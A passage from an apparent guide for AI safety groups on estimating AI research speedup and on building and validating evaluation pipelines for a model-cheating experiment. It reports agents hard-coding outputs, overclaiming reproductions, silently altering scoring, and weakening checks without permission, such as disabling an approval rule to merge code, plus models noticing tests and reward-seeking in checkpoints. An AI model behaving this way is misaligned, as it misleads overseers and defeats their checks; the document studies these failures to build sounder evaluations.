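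The 20-day example assumes that the experiment always needs the same amount of code and the same amount of everything else. Over several months, a researcher has more freedom. When code becomes cheap, the researcher can choose projects that need more of it, or write a program to do something they used to do by hand. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate how much faster researchers become when they can adjust in this way. It has five quantities:

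- a is the share of working time that went on coding before AI.
- s is the coding speedup, meaning how many times more code a researcher produces per hour.
- e is substitutability, meaning how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. At e = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine.
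- M is the growth in code output.
- U is the researcher speedup. A value of 3 means that AI is as useful as doing everything three times faster. (It has nothing to do with the date U in the test for postponing research.)

The simplest case is e = 1, known to economists as a Cobb-Douglas function. If C is the amount of code and O the amount of other work, the value of the research is

C^a × O^(1−a)

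A researcher who divides time in the best way then keeps spending the same share of it on coding, however fast coding becomes. Code output therefore grows by exactly the coding speedup, so M = s. Kwa assumes that AI does not speed up the other work at all, which means that O stays the same and

U = s^a = M^a

Kwa set M to 8, using Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's production systems, up from a few per cent in February 2025. Kwa set a to 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked thought reasonable. These values give a researcher speedup of U = 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

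For other values of e, the researcher moves time towards coding or away from it, and

U = [a × s^(e−1) + (1 − a)]^(1/(e−1))

Anthropic published M but not s, so Kwa needed an equation that connects them. Code output grows by the speedup per hour multiplied by the change in the time spent coding. For a researcher who divides time in the best way, the coding time changes by a factor of (s/U)^(e−1). Multiplying that by s gives

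M = s^e × U^(1−e)

With M = 8 and a = 0.5, each value of e allows only one value of s and one of U. Kwa calculated these:

| Substitutability e | Coding speedup s | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

U hardly changes from one row to the next. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people write eight times as much code only when coding has become extremely fast, and they spend the time saved on the other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the eightfold growth.

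The stability is partly luck. Kwa showed that e has almost no effect on U when M is close to 7.39, the square of Euler's number, and Anthropic's M is 8. If code output had grown twentyfold instead, changing e from 1 to 2 would raise U from about 4.5 to 6.0.

There is no row for e = 0 because M = 8 is impossible there. If code and other work cannot replace each other at all, the formula for U becomes

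U = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

which is the 20-day example again, with 1.8 for a tenfold coding speedup. However fast coding gets, U cannot pass 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when half the time went on coding. Code output cannot more than double either, because nobody has a use for more code than the other work can keep up with. Anthropic's output grew eightfold, so its researchers must have found other uses for code. Kwa also thought it reasonable to rule out values of e below 0.5, since they would require a coding speedup of more than 23 and would have staff spending less than 17% of their time coding.

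A safety group with ten days to test a model is much closer to e = 0. It has a fixed experiment to finish, and extra code can't replace having people read the transcripts or getting another organisation to agree to the scoring rule. The same group might well get a speedup of 2.8 over a year in which it can pick its projects, but less than 2 during the test, when speed matters most. To get the larger speedup then, it would have to replace slow work with code before the test begins, for instance by building and testing an AI judge that reduces the number of transcripts people need to read.

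### How much of the extra code is useful

Kwa's estimate treats lines of code as a measure of useful output, and he discussed several reasons to doubt that measure. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the developers who had done tasks both with and without AI added more lines when they could use it, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. If Anthropic's code had come to use 1.83 times as many lines for the same work (the central figure), useful output would have grown about 4.4 times instead of eight, and the simple formula would give a speedup of 2.1.

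Kwa did not think wordier code could explain most of the growth. By his account, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he had heard that newer models were not much wordier than older ones. He was not very confident, because researchers who no longer have time to read their code might let it bloat further.

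Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code is worth having if it takes almost no effort to produce, but it would increase the line count much more than it would speed up the research. Kwa partly accounted for this with a second version of the model, in which AI speeds up routine coding far more than high-stakes coding. If half of the old coding time went to routine code, an eightfold increase in lines would mean that routine coding had become about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times faster. The researcher speedup would then be 2.49, and other plausible shares of routine code gave between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for wordiness as well lowered the range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

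People may also write more code because they enjoy it. The model assumes researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, and Kwa conceded that convenience, fun and company policy could all keep them from doing so.

The most important assumption may be the value of a, the share of time researchers spent coding before they had agents. If a was 0.3 instead of 0.5, the simple formula gives a speedup of 8^0.3, or 1.9. If it was 0.7, the speedup is 4.3. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about a and kept it at 0.5 for simplicity. A safety group can make a better estimate for its own work by looking at how its staff spent their time on past experiments.

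Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed. One of them, Nate Rush, agreed that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa was reading too much into a single number. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times wordier and about half of what remains has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5 times. With a = 0.5, that would make researchers only about 1.6 times faster. But Kwa's figure of 2.83 leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and a speedup of 1.3 on that work would raise it to 3.22.

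### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's own estimate was lower than Kwa's. In April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview, the company said that the speedup of its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that AI was helping mostly with engineering rather than with research judgement. Kwa thought the difference arose mainly because he and Anthropic were estimating different quantities. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Kwa used a rule from Greenblatt, in which

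progress speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.83 times faster speed up progress by a factor of 1.77. At Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times faster, the factor is about 1.66. The pace of progress doubles only when researchers work about 3.5 times faster, so a company could truthfully report that its pace had less than doubled while its researchers worked more than twice as fast.

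Estimates of the speedup rose during the year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

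If progress has doubled, Greenblatt's rule puts the researcher speedup at about 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrived at a much higher number. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that models improve through more training compute and better methods, and that researchers mainly affect the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

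Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, in which case making progress two to three times faster takes a labour speedup of the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She guessed that the speedup needed might now be about tenfold. She pictured a researcher with a tenfold speedup as living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten colleagues.

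Cotra's figure fits with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times more productive. METR's first trial showed that such self-reports are weak evidence. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was a fourfold gain, but in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that it was unclear what the company meant by productivity. Cautious outsiders have been wrong too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

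The same doubling of progress could mean that researchers work 3.5 times faster or ten times faster, depending on how much of the progress comes from computing power. The less computing power a team has, the sooner its faster researchers run out of experiments they can run. Most safety groups have far less computing power per person than Anthropic does, and they work with the models companies sell rather than the stronger ones those companies keep for themselves.

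## Building a pipeline on demand and checking it

A coding agent can write the code for the cheating experiment in an afternoon, but checking that the code really measures cheating takes longer and is easier to get wrong. A crash delays the group by an hour or two, but if the pipeline can't read its logs and therefore reports 0% cheating, the group may not notice, because 0% is a plausible and welcome result.

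### How often a first attempt works

In May 2026, Zhou, Woo and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, which directly measured how well language models write code to evaluate AI agents. They collected 20 agents, including a trip planner, a career adviser and an assistant that manages network switches. For each agent, they made one generic request and one specific request, such as measuring the precision of its recommendations, which gave 40 attempts per method. An attempt succeeded only if the code ran the first time and produced a meaningful result. It failed if every score was zero, or if the code tested invented data instead of the agent's recorded runs.

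With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the code, the results were:

| Method | Valid evaluation on the first run |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant that sees only the agent's source code | 60% |
| Coding assistant that also sees the recorded runs | 35% |
| The same, but it writes a plan first | 30% |
| The same, with a plan and prepared evaluation skills | 65% |

The skills are packages that the researchers wrote in advance. They contain step-by-step instructions for designing an evaluation, templates, reusable code for reading the recorded runs, and a way to look up current documentation for programming libraries.

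The rise from 30% to 65% is the fairest measure of what the skills add. The larger rise from 17.5% also includes the benefit of giving the model tools and letting it work in many steps. The 60% for assistants that saw only the source code is too high, because some of their evaluations ran on dummy stand-ins instead of checking what the real agent had done.

Without the skills, the assistants used too many metrics, about 12 per agent, and favoured figures such as response times over measures of whether the agent had done its job. They also wrote bloated code. The assistant that planned first wrote an average of 1,902 lines, compared with 289 for the one with skills. Across the 20 agents, the longer code included 11 report-writing programs that were never run.

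Their code also did less than their plans described. The plan for evaluating the career adviser was 1,031 lines long and called for expert ratings from 1 to 5, but the code only looked for certain keywords. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by matching them against 30 verbs, so "the museum was closed" earned as much as a detailed plan for a visit. This mismatch would be the worst of the failures in the cheating experiment. If the plan describes a judge that reads each solution, but the code searches for words like "hack", the pipeline will report a low cheating rate for any model that cheats without mentioning it.

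Much of the skills' benefit came from the documentation. Without it, the success rate fell from 65% to 20%, because the code used wrong names for the models it had to call. Even with all the skills, 14 of the 40 attempts failed. Nine of those failures came from one library setting, and Zhou and colleagues estimated that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. They tested only Claude models that are now about a year old, so current agents probably need less help.

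### Writing the specification

The group starts with a specification, a short document that describes what the agent should build and how people will know it works. For the cheating experiment, it would define what counts as a cheat, give the rate as cheats divided by attempts, and set the number of runs and of attempts per run.

The evaluation plan should be short and ask for very few metrics. In the AWS study, plans averaged 134 lines with the skills and 584 without them. Without the skills, Sonnet generally produced better evaluations when it skipped the plan and started coding. With one metric per evaluation, all the methods Zhou and colleagues compared succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. With five metrics, the assistants without skills succeeded 30% to 40% of the time.

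The specification should also say what the log must record. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), that includes the grader's input, its scoring instructions and its decision, stored next to the model's submission. Without these grader records, nobody can find out later why the grader flagged a run.

Missing details in a specification tend to produce odd verdicts. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which an agent builds programming benchmarks from the company's own code changes. Engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and rated five as wrong. In all five, the grader had failed solutions for lacking details that the task description left out. In the cheating experiment, such a gap would make honest solutions fail the hidden tests, and a careless grader could count them as cheats.

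### Letting the agent build

Agents do well when they start from working code and can measure their own progress. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test of 100 research problems, each with a working starter solution that an agent has up to 12 hours to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of the problems, respectively, and on average did so within two hours.

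Researchers at Berkeley removed the key code from 48 published computer science papers and left the rest in place. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 wrote better code than the original in 28 cases. A group should therefore give its agent an existing framework such as Inspect, and an older model to run, instead of an empty folder.

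Many faults at this stage are unrelated to the research question. While Shahidi and colleagues were developing their system, one model scored 0% because its name in the settings was invalid. The agent in charge mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The system then accepted a faulty benchmark, which the researchers had to retract. They now check that every run looks healthy before anyone reads its score, by counting its turns, tool calls and amount of text.

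The harness can distort results without any obvious error. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same 39 tasks in different harnesses, and it solved 95% in one and 51% in another. In a cheating experiment, a model that cannot get its commands to work may have fewer chances to cheat, so a bad harness could make it look more honest than it is.

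Experiments that look inside a model carry a further risk because agents have had trouble with niche interpretability libraries. In 2025 they kept failing with NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activity, even when they had working examples. Code that misuses a library can still print a number, so the researcher needs to check the code on at least one measurement whose answer is already known.

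Code that passes its tests may still need work before it can be used. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Those that had passed the tests needed about 26 more minutes of work each, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

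The sample is tiny and the model is old. Most of the faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting, which hardly matter in a pipeline that a group will use for ten days. But one of the four passing attempts also had a fault in its core function, which would be serious even in a pipeline used so briefly.

### Locking the evaluation files

The task set, the hidden tests, the grader and the code that computes the rate all determine the result. The group should make these files read-only for the building agent as soon as they exist.

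If the scoring is not locked, an agent may change it unasked while fixing an error, as the 2025 interpretability researchers found. For example, if an evaluation stops because two tables of numbers have different shapes, the agent's repair may also change the score.

A score that jumps after a bug fix is a warning sign, but a small change is easy to miss. Computing a hash of each locked file and comparing it with the original hash before every run is safer. A hash is a short string that changes if any character in the file does. Benchmark Factory uses hashes to protect the list of tasks that it keeps out of the agent's repairs.

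Locked files can contain mistakes, so the group needs a rule for changing them. Shahidi and colleagues change the grader only on evidence from outside the benchmark, then freeze it again. They also set the order in which the agent may try repairs. It first changes which tasks it collects, and it moves the pass mark last because moving it is the easiest way to make a bad benchmark look good. In the cheating experiment, a person could approve each change to the grader and then re-score all earlier runs, so that the same rule applies to every model.

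### Running known-answer cases

Next the group runs the pipeline on solutions that people have confirmed are honest and on planted cheats of every kind listed in the specification. The grader should pass the honest solutions and flag the cheats.

The planted cases should include a run in which the model cheats and then reports honest work. Shahidi and colleagues deliberately broke their grader in several ways to see whether their checks would catch the faults. One broken version read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It still ranked the models in the right order, and the checks rejected it only because nearly every solution passed. A grader that also read the record of each run did much better. When an agent made no edits and claimed success, this grader identified the false claim every time.

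A whole model can also serve as a known-answer case. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool from Anthropic that generates tests for a behaviour a researcher describes. They instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits, one at a time, and the tool could tell the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. So when a known-answer case fails, the supposed answer may be wrong. For the cheating experiment, the group could instruct an older model to cheat whenever it can.

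A few successes prove less than they seem to. Suppose the grader catches 20 planted cheats out of 20. A grader that misses 14% of cheats would still do that about one time in 20, because

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

so the group can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 14%. False alarms take more cases, since most models cheat in a minority of runs. To be equally sure that the grader wrongly flags fewer than 3% of honest runs, the group needs about 100 honest runs without a single false alarm.

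### Reproducing one published result

Planted cases test only the grader. To test the rest, the group can run the whole pipeline on an older model with a published cheating rate on the same tasks. If the harness uses a different prompt or allows two tries where the original experiment allowed three, the measured rate will probably differ from the published one.

Agents have become good at rerunning other people's code. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to run the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Nadgir and colleagues found one combination of model and harness that solved every task in a corrected version of the benchmark.

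Rebuilding an experiment from its description is much harder. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four models tried to reproduce the central result of each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best success rate was 41% when the code, data and trained models were available, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code. Claude, GPT and Gemini models were too expensive to include, so the strongest agents would probably score higher.

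The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rebuild the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the original authors' program. When they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before using much computing power. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power was rarely the problem.

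The agents were also bad at judging their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, while a separate AI auditor confirmed 73. One model claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. The confidence that agents report is no more reliable. In repeated runs on CORE-Bench, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. A person or a separate program should therefore compare the numbers.

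The group can also require evidence before accepting a result. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes a prepared skill that turns each claim in a paper into a target and lets the agent finish only when its files contain evidence for every target. All 12 runs on four papers passed this check, but repeated runs differed in how closely their numbers matched the originals.

An agent that can see the expected answer may simply copy it, as happened in a few of the RECLAIM runs. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed from the paper the figure that an agent had to reproduce. Leading agents still sometimes hard-coded their outputs. A small model that the researchers trained to direct a coding agent took fewer such shortcuts. A safety group can give its agent the published method and some intermediate figures but hold back the final cheating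 rate.

If the two rates differ, the published result may be wrong. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun the code and data behind 4,452 economics articles, and the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460. The rates can also differ by chance, especially if the published rate comes from only 100 or so attempts, so the group should decide before the run how large a gap it will accept.

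### Having a second agent build independently

The group can then have another agent build a second grader from the same specification without seeing the existing code. Both graders score the same transcripts, and the group compares their verdicts on each one, because two graders can both report 10% while flagging different transcripts. If the graders disagree on 12 of 200 transcripts, a person reads those 12 to settle the disagreements.

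Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake. In the AWS study, nine of Sonnet's 14 failures had the same cause. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed, but never for that reason. The second agent should therefore run on a different model, ideally from another company. Even then, both agents may fill a gap in the specification with the same wrong guess. If they guess differently, the group can see which part of the specification to rewrite.

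Independent attempts to check the same paper often conflict. In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference over 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers.

An option that takes less work is to have the second agent review the first one's work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. The best checkers found about 30% of the errors in January 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each, and code that an agent wrote in a hurry may have several. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) discusses an experiment in which hundreds of agents reviewed one another's studies, and concludes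 that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code. So the reviewing agent should run the grader on the known-answer cases as well as read the grader's code.

### Reading transcripts by hand

Finally, people have to read some of the new model's runs. Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of their best agents on CORE-Bench and found errors in 15 of its 45 tasks. Twenty tasks had a shortcut, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running the code. These faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to reach them.

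The cheating experiment has the same weakness. The pipeline can pass every check on older models and then fail on a new one that cheats in a way nobody anticipated. Researchers cannot test for this until they have the new model.

Reading transcripts can also change how we interpret a score. In Petri, another Anthropic tool, an AI "auditor" plays out test scenarios with the model under study, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the developers made the scenarios more realistic. The transcripts suggested this was because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane material, and some models missed them. Similarly, a low cheating rate may mean only that the model never noticed it could edit the tests.

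Some models also recognise that they are in a test and may behave better because of it. Petri's developers rewrote their scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible steps by the auditor. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. The developers expect the changes to help with models that notice the test without saying so, but have no firm evidence of how much.

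The group can't read every run, so it has to choose which ones to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) starts with deciding what the reader wants to find out, for example whether the evaluation worked as intended. Nadgir and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious passages, then manually inspected every failed or flagged task. For the cheating experiment, the group could sensibly read every run on which the two graders disagree, some of the runs that both flagged, and a random sample of the runs that neither flagged. Only the random sample can reveal a kind of cheating that both graders miss.

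### What to prepare so that the rest can wait

The AWS result suggests that building on demand works much better when a group has prepared for it. The same model with the same tools succeeded about twice as often when it had material that people had written beforehand. Preparation also helped Shahidi and colleagues, whose system produced a 40-task benchmark for comparing two add-ons to a coding agent. The benchmark passed all the checks within an hour, but that speed depended on an existing evaluation platform and existing checks.

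Petri and Bloom are ready-made tools of this kind. With Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour and can add example transcripts. The tool then identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, simulates the user and any software that the model calls, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to create tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and they reported results for 16 models.

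People could trust those results because the developers had already done the slower work of labelling 40 transcripts by hand and comparing 11 possible judges with their own scores. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a correlation of 0.86 with their scores.

Petri is better for finding unexpected behaviour, and Bloom for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 sets of scenario instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. In 2026 Anthropic combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see Petri's results as neutral.

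Neither tool would replace the cheating pipeline. Bloom's agent makes up the responses of the software the model calls, but the cheating experiment has to run real code against real tests. Results also depend on which model plays the user. For one odd habit, the gap between the altered and the ordinary model was about six points when Opus 4.1 played the user and about one point when GPT-5 did. A group that switches to a newer model for the user has to repeat the checks.

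A group can also prepare its own coding agents, for example by having one write a guide to a particular library based on its own mistakes. The agent reads the documentation, tries a series of small tasks, records what it misunderstood and then looks for other ways to do the same tasks. A fresh agent then attempts a task with only the guide, to test whether the guide is enough.

Another way is a structured sandbox, in which the code for loading data, running the experiment and scoring it already works. The researchers who proposed both approaches in 2025 built a sandbox for sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. An agent could try a new design there without understanding the whole set-or changing the scoring code. For the cheating experiment, a sandbox might contain the isolated test environment, the locked grader and a place to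 add new tasks.

Building in advance and building on demand therefore partly complement each other. A group that already has a specification template, known-answer cases, a sandbox and a guide to its libraries can leave most of the harness and pipeline code until the model arrives. If it has none of these, it will have to produce them during the test window or skip some of the checks.

Prepared material goes out of date, though a skill goes stale more slowly if it looks up current documentation. When a better coding agent comes out, the group can test it on the same small task with and without the guide, and drop the guide if it no longer helps.

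## Data that cannot be collected at short notice

The pipeline for the cheating experiment needs test problems, transcripts, labels and records of earlier models. Collecting this data may take weeks, and some of it may no longer exist, because checkpoints and logs survive only if somebody saves them at the time. Labelling requires human judgement, transcripts of real misbehaviour require real users, and test problems are useful only while they stay out of training data. A model can generate much of the other data on request.

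### Checkpoints and logs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 to study whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader. They took an early and a late checkpoint from a run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the roles are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

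The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when they said the grader wanted honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's stated preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which nobody could have measured on the finished model alone.

Saving a checkpoint costs very little compared with making it again. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all their intermediate checkpoints. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. One checkpoint of that version takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred would fit on a large hard drive. Without saved checkpoints,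 anyone who needed one from the middle of the run would have to repeat weeks of training, and the new run would not match the original exactly.

Studying saved checkpoints also takes little computing. The main experiments in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* (2026) used 37 early checkpoints of a small Olmo model and 20 of a larger one, and took about six hours of computing on Apple hardware.

Outsiders can rarely reconstruct checkpoints that a developer keeps to itself. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves more widely. In open models this happened late in training, so stopping at the right checkpoint could prevent most of it. The researchers tried to get intermediate versions of GPT-4o by splitting the training data and fine-tuning in stages, but small portions had no measurable effect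 and large ones skipped the point where the behaviour changed. They trained more slowly instead, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment. They guessed that checkpoints would have raised this to between 95% and 100%.

Similar losses occur with logs. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it again and have only their old transcripts. They can apply a new scoring rule if they kept the full transcripts, but not if they kept only the cheating rate. A coding agent can write a script in minutes to save the transcripts, but someone has to think of it before the model is withdrawn.

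### Labels from people

Human labels can show how reliable an AI judge is only if the labellers agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading when cheating is rare. If two readers each flag 10% of runs at random, they agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two readers who agree on 90% of these runs have a kappa of only 0.44 (0.08/0.18).

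Agent transcripts take a long time to read. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts in which agents cheat on machine-learning research tasks. Half of the transcripts are longer than a million characters, and the typical one has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. Reading every word at a normal speed would take about 12 hours for a typical transcript and over 2,000 hours for the set, roughly a year of full-time work. People skim computer output, so the true figure would be lower.

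Li, Jin and colleagues avoided most of this reading. For the cheats they planted, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked every transcript, and people labelled only the transcripts on which the two models disagreed. For naturally occurring cheats, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out candidates and people audited them.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it useful to start with an AI reviewer that flagged too much, then refine its instructions by reading what it flagged. This works because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case the reviewer missed.

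Models are less reliable as the only labellers. The best model on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 at identifying the exact cheating commands, on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false accusations. Deciding whether a run contains any cheating is easier. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 87% to 98% of runs, depending on which model produced them, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.96. As with two independently built graders, this agreement does not prove that the verdicts are right.

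*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares a model judge with two human experts. The experts labelled 150 answers that models had written from company documents, and agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.85. The judge averaged 0.77 against the experts' settled labels. It reached 0.93 on whether an answer pointed out a contradiction between documents, but only 0.68 on whether it strictly followed instructions.

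People also find vague categories harder. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed model-generated cheating transcripts. They accepted about 81%, with a kappa of 0.82, and rejected more in the subjective categories.

A group can therefore leave most of the labelling to a model if people have labelled enough transcripts to check it. Suppose a reader needs half an hour per transcript when a model points out suspicious passages. Two readers who each label 200 transcripts will each need 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work, before they discuss their disagreements. Finding the readers may take longer. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback.

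Some labelled data is already public. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of manually reviewed transcripts that includes cheating, deliberate underperformance and honest runs. METR was using AI monitors and made MALT because it had no verified examples to test them on. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines MALT with several other sets.

### Transcripts of real misbehaviour

Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, so collecting examples takes many users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public data set SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened a check on its own work without permission. One agent switched off a rule requiring another person to approve changes, merged its code and switched the rule back on. At a rate of 1.9%, finding 100 such cases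 would take about 5,300 sessions.

Even researchers who run agents to collect examples of cheating may get too few. Li, Jin and colleagues found that their agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways. They ended up with 41 natural cases and planted 128 more.

AI companies have far more real conversations than anyone else, but privacy rules limit what they can use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and excluded temporary chats and chats from business customers. Software removed identifying details before the researchers used the text, and they published only overall rates.

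Researchers cut conversations off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply, which let them estimate its behaviour before release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But after release, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something 21 times as often as the method had predicted.

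Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access in return for explicit consent to publish their anonymised conversations. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Williams and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, and WildChat may predict other companies' models less well.

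A small group can also record its own work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute used its staff's sessions with Claude Code as examples of real use. Colleagues can consent in a day, whereas agreeing terms with a company for sharing its users' data may take months. AI models can remove names and search the sessions for rare events, but they can't make the real use that produces those sessions happen faster.

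Real failures seem to make good tests. OpenAI wrote tests based on its long-running model's failures and found that improving the model's performance on them also made it behave more safely in real use. This is a company's account of its own product, but invented tests often lack this kind of evidence.

### Keeping test problems out of training data

A test problem loses much of its value if the model has trained on it. In the cheating experiment, a model might have memorized the honest solution and not need to cheat, or it might have learned in training that the tests are impossible.

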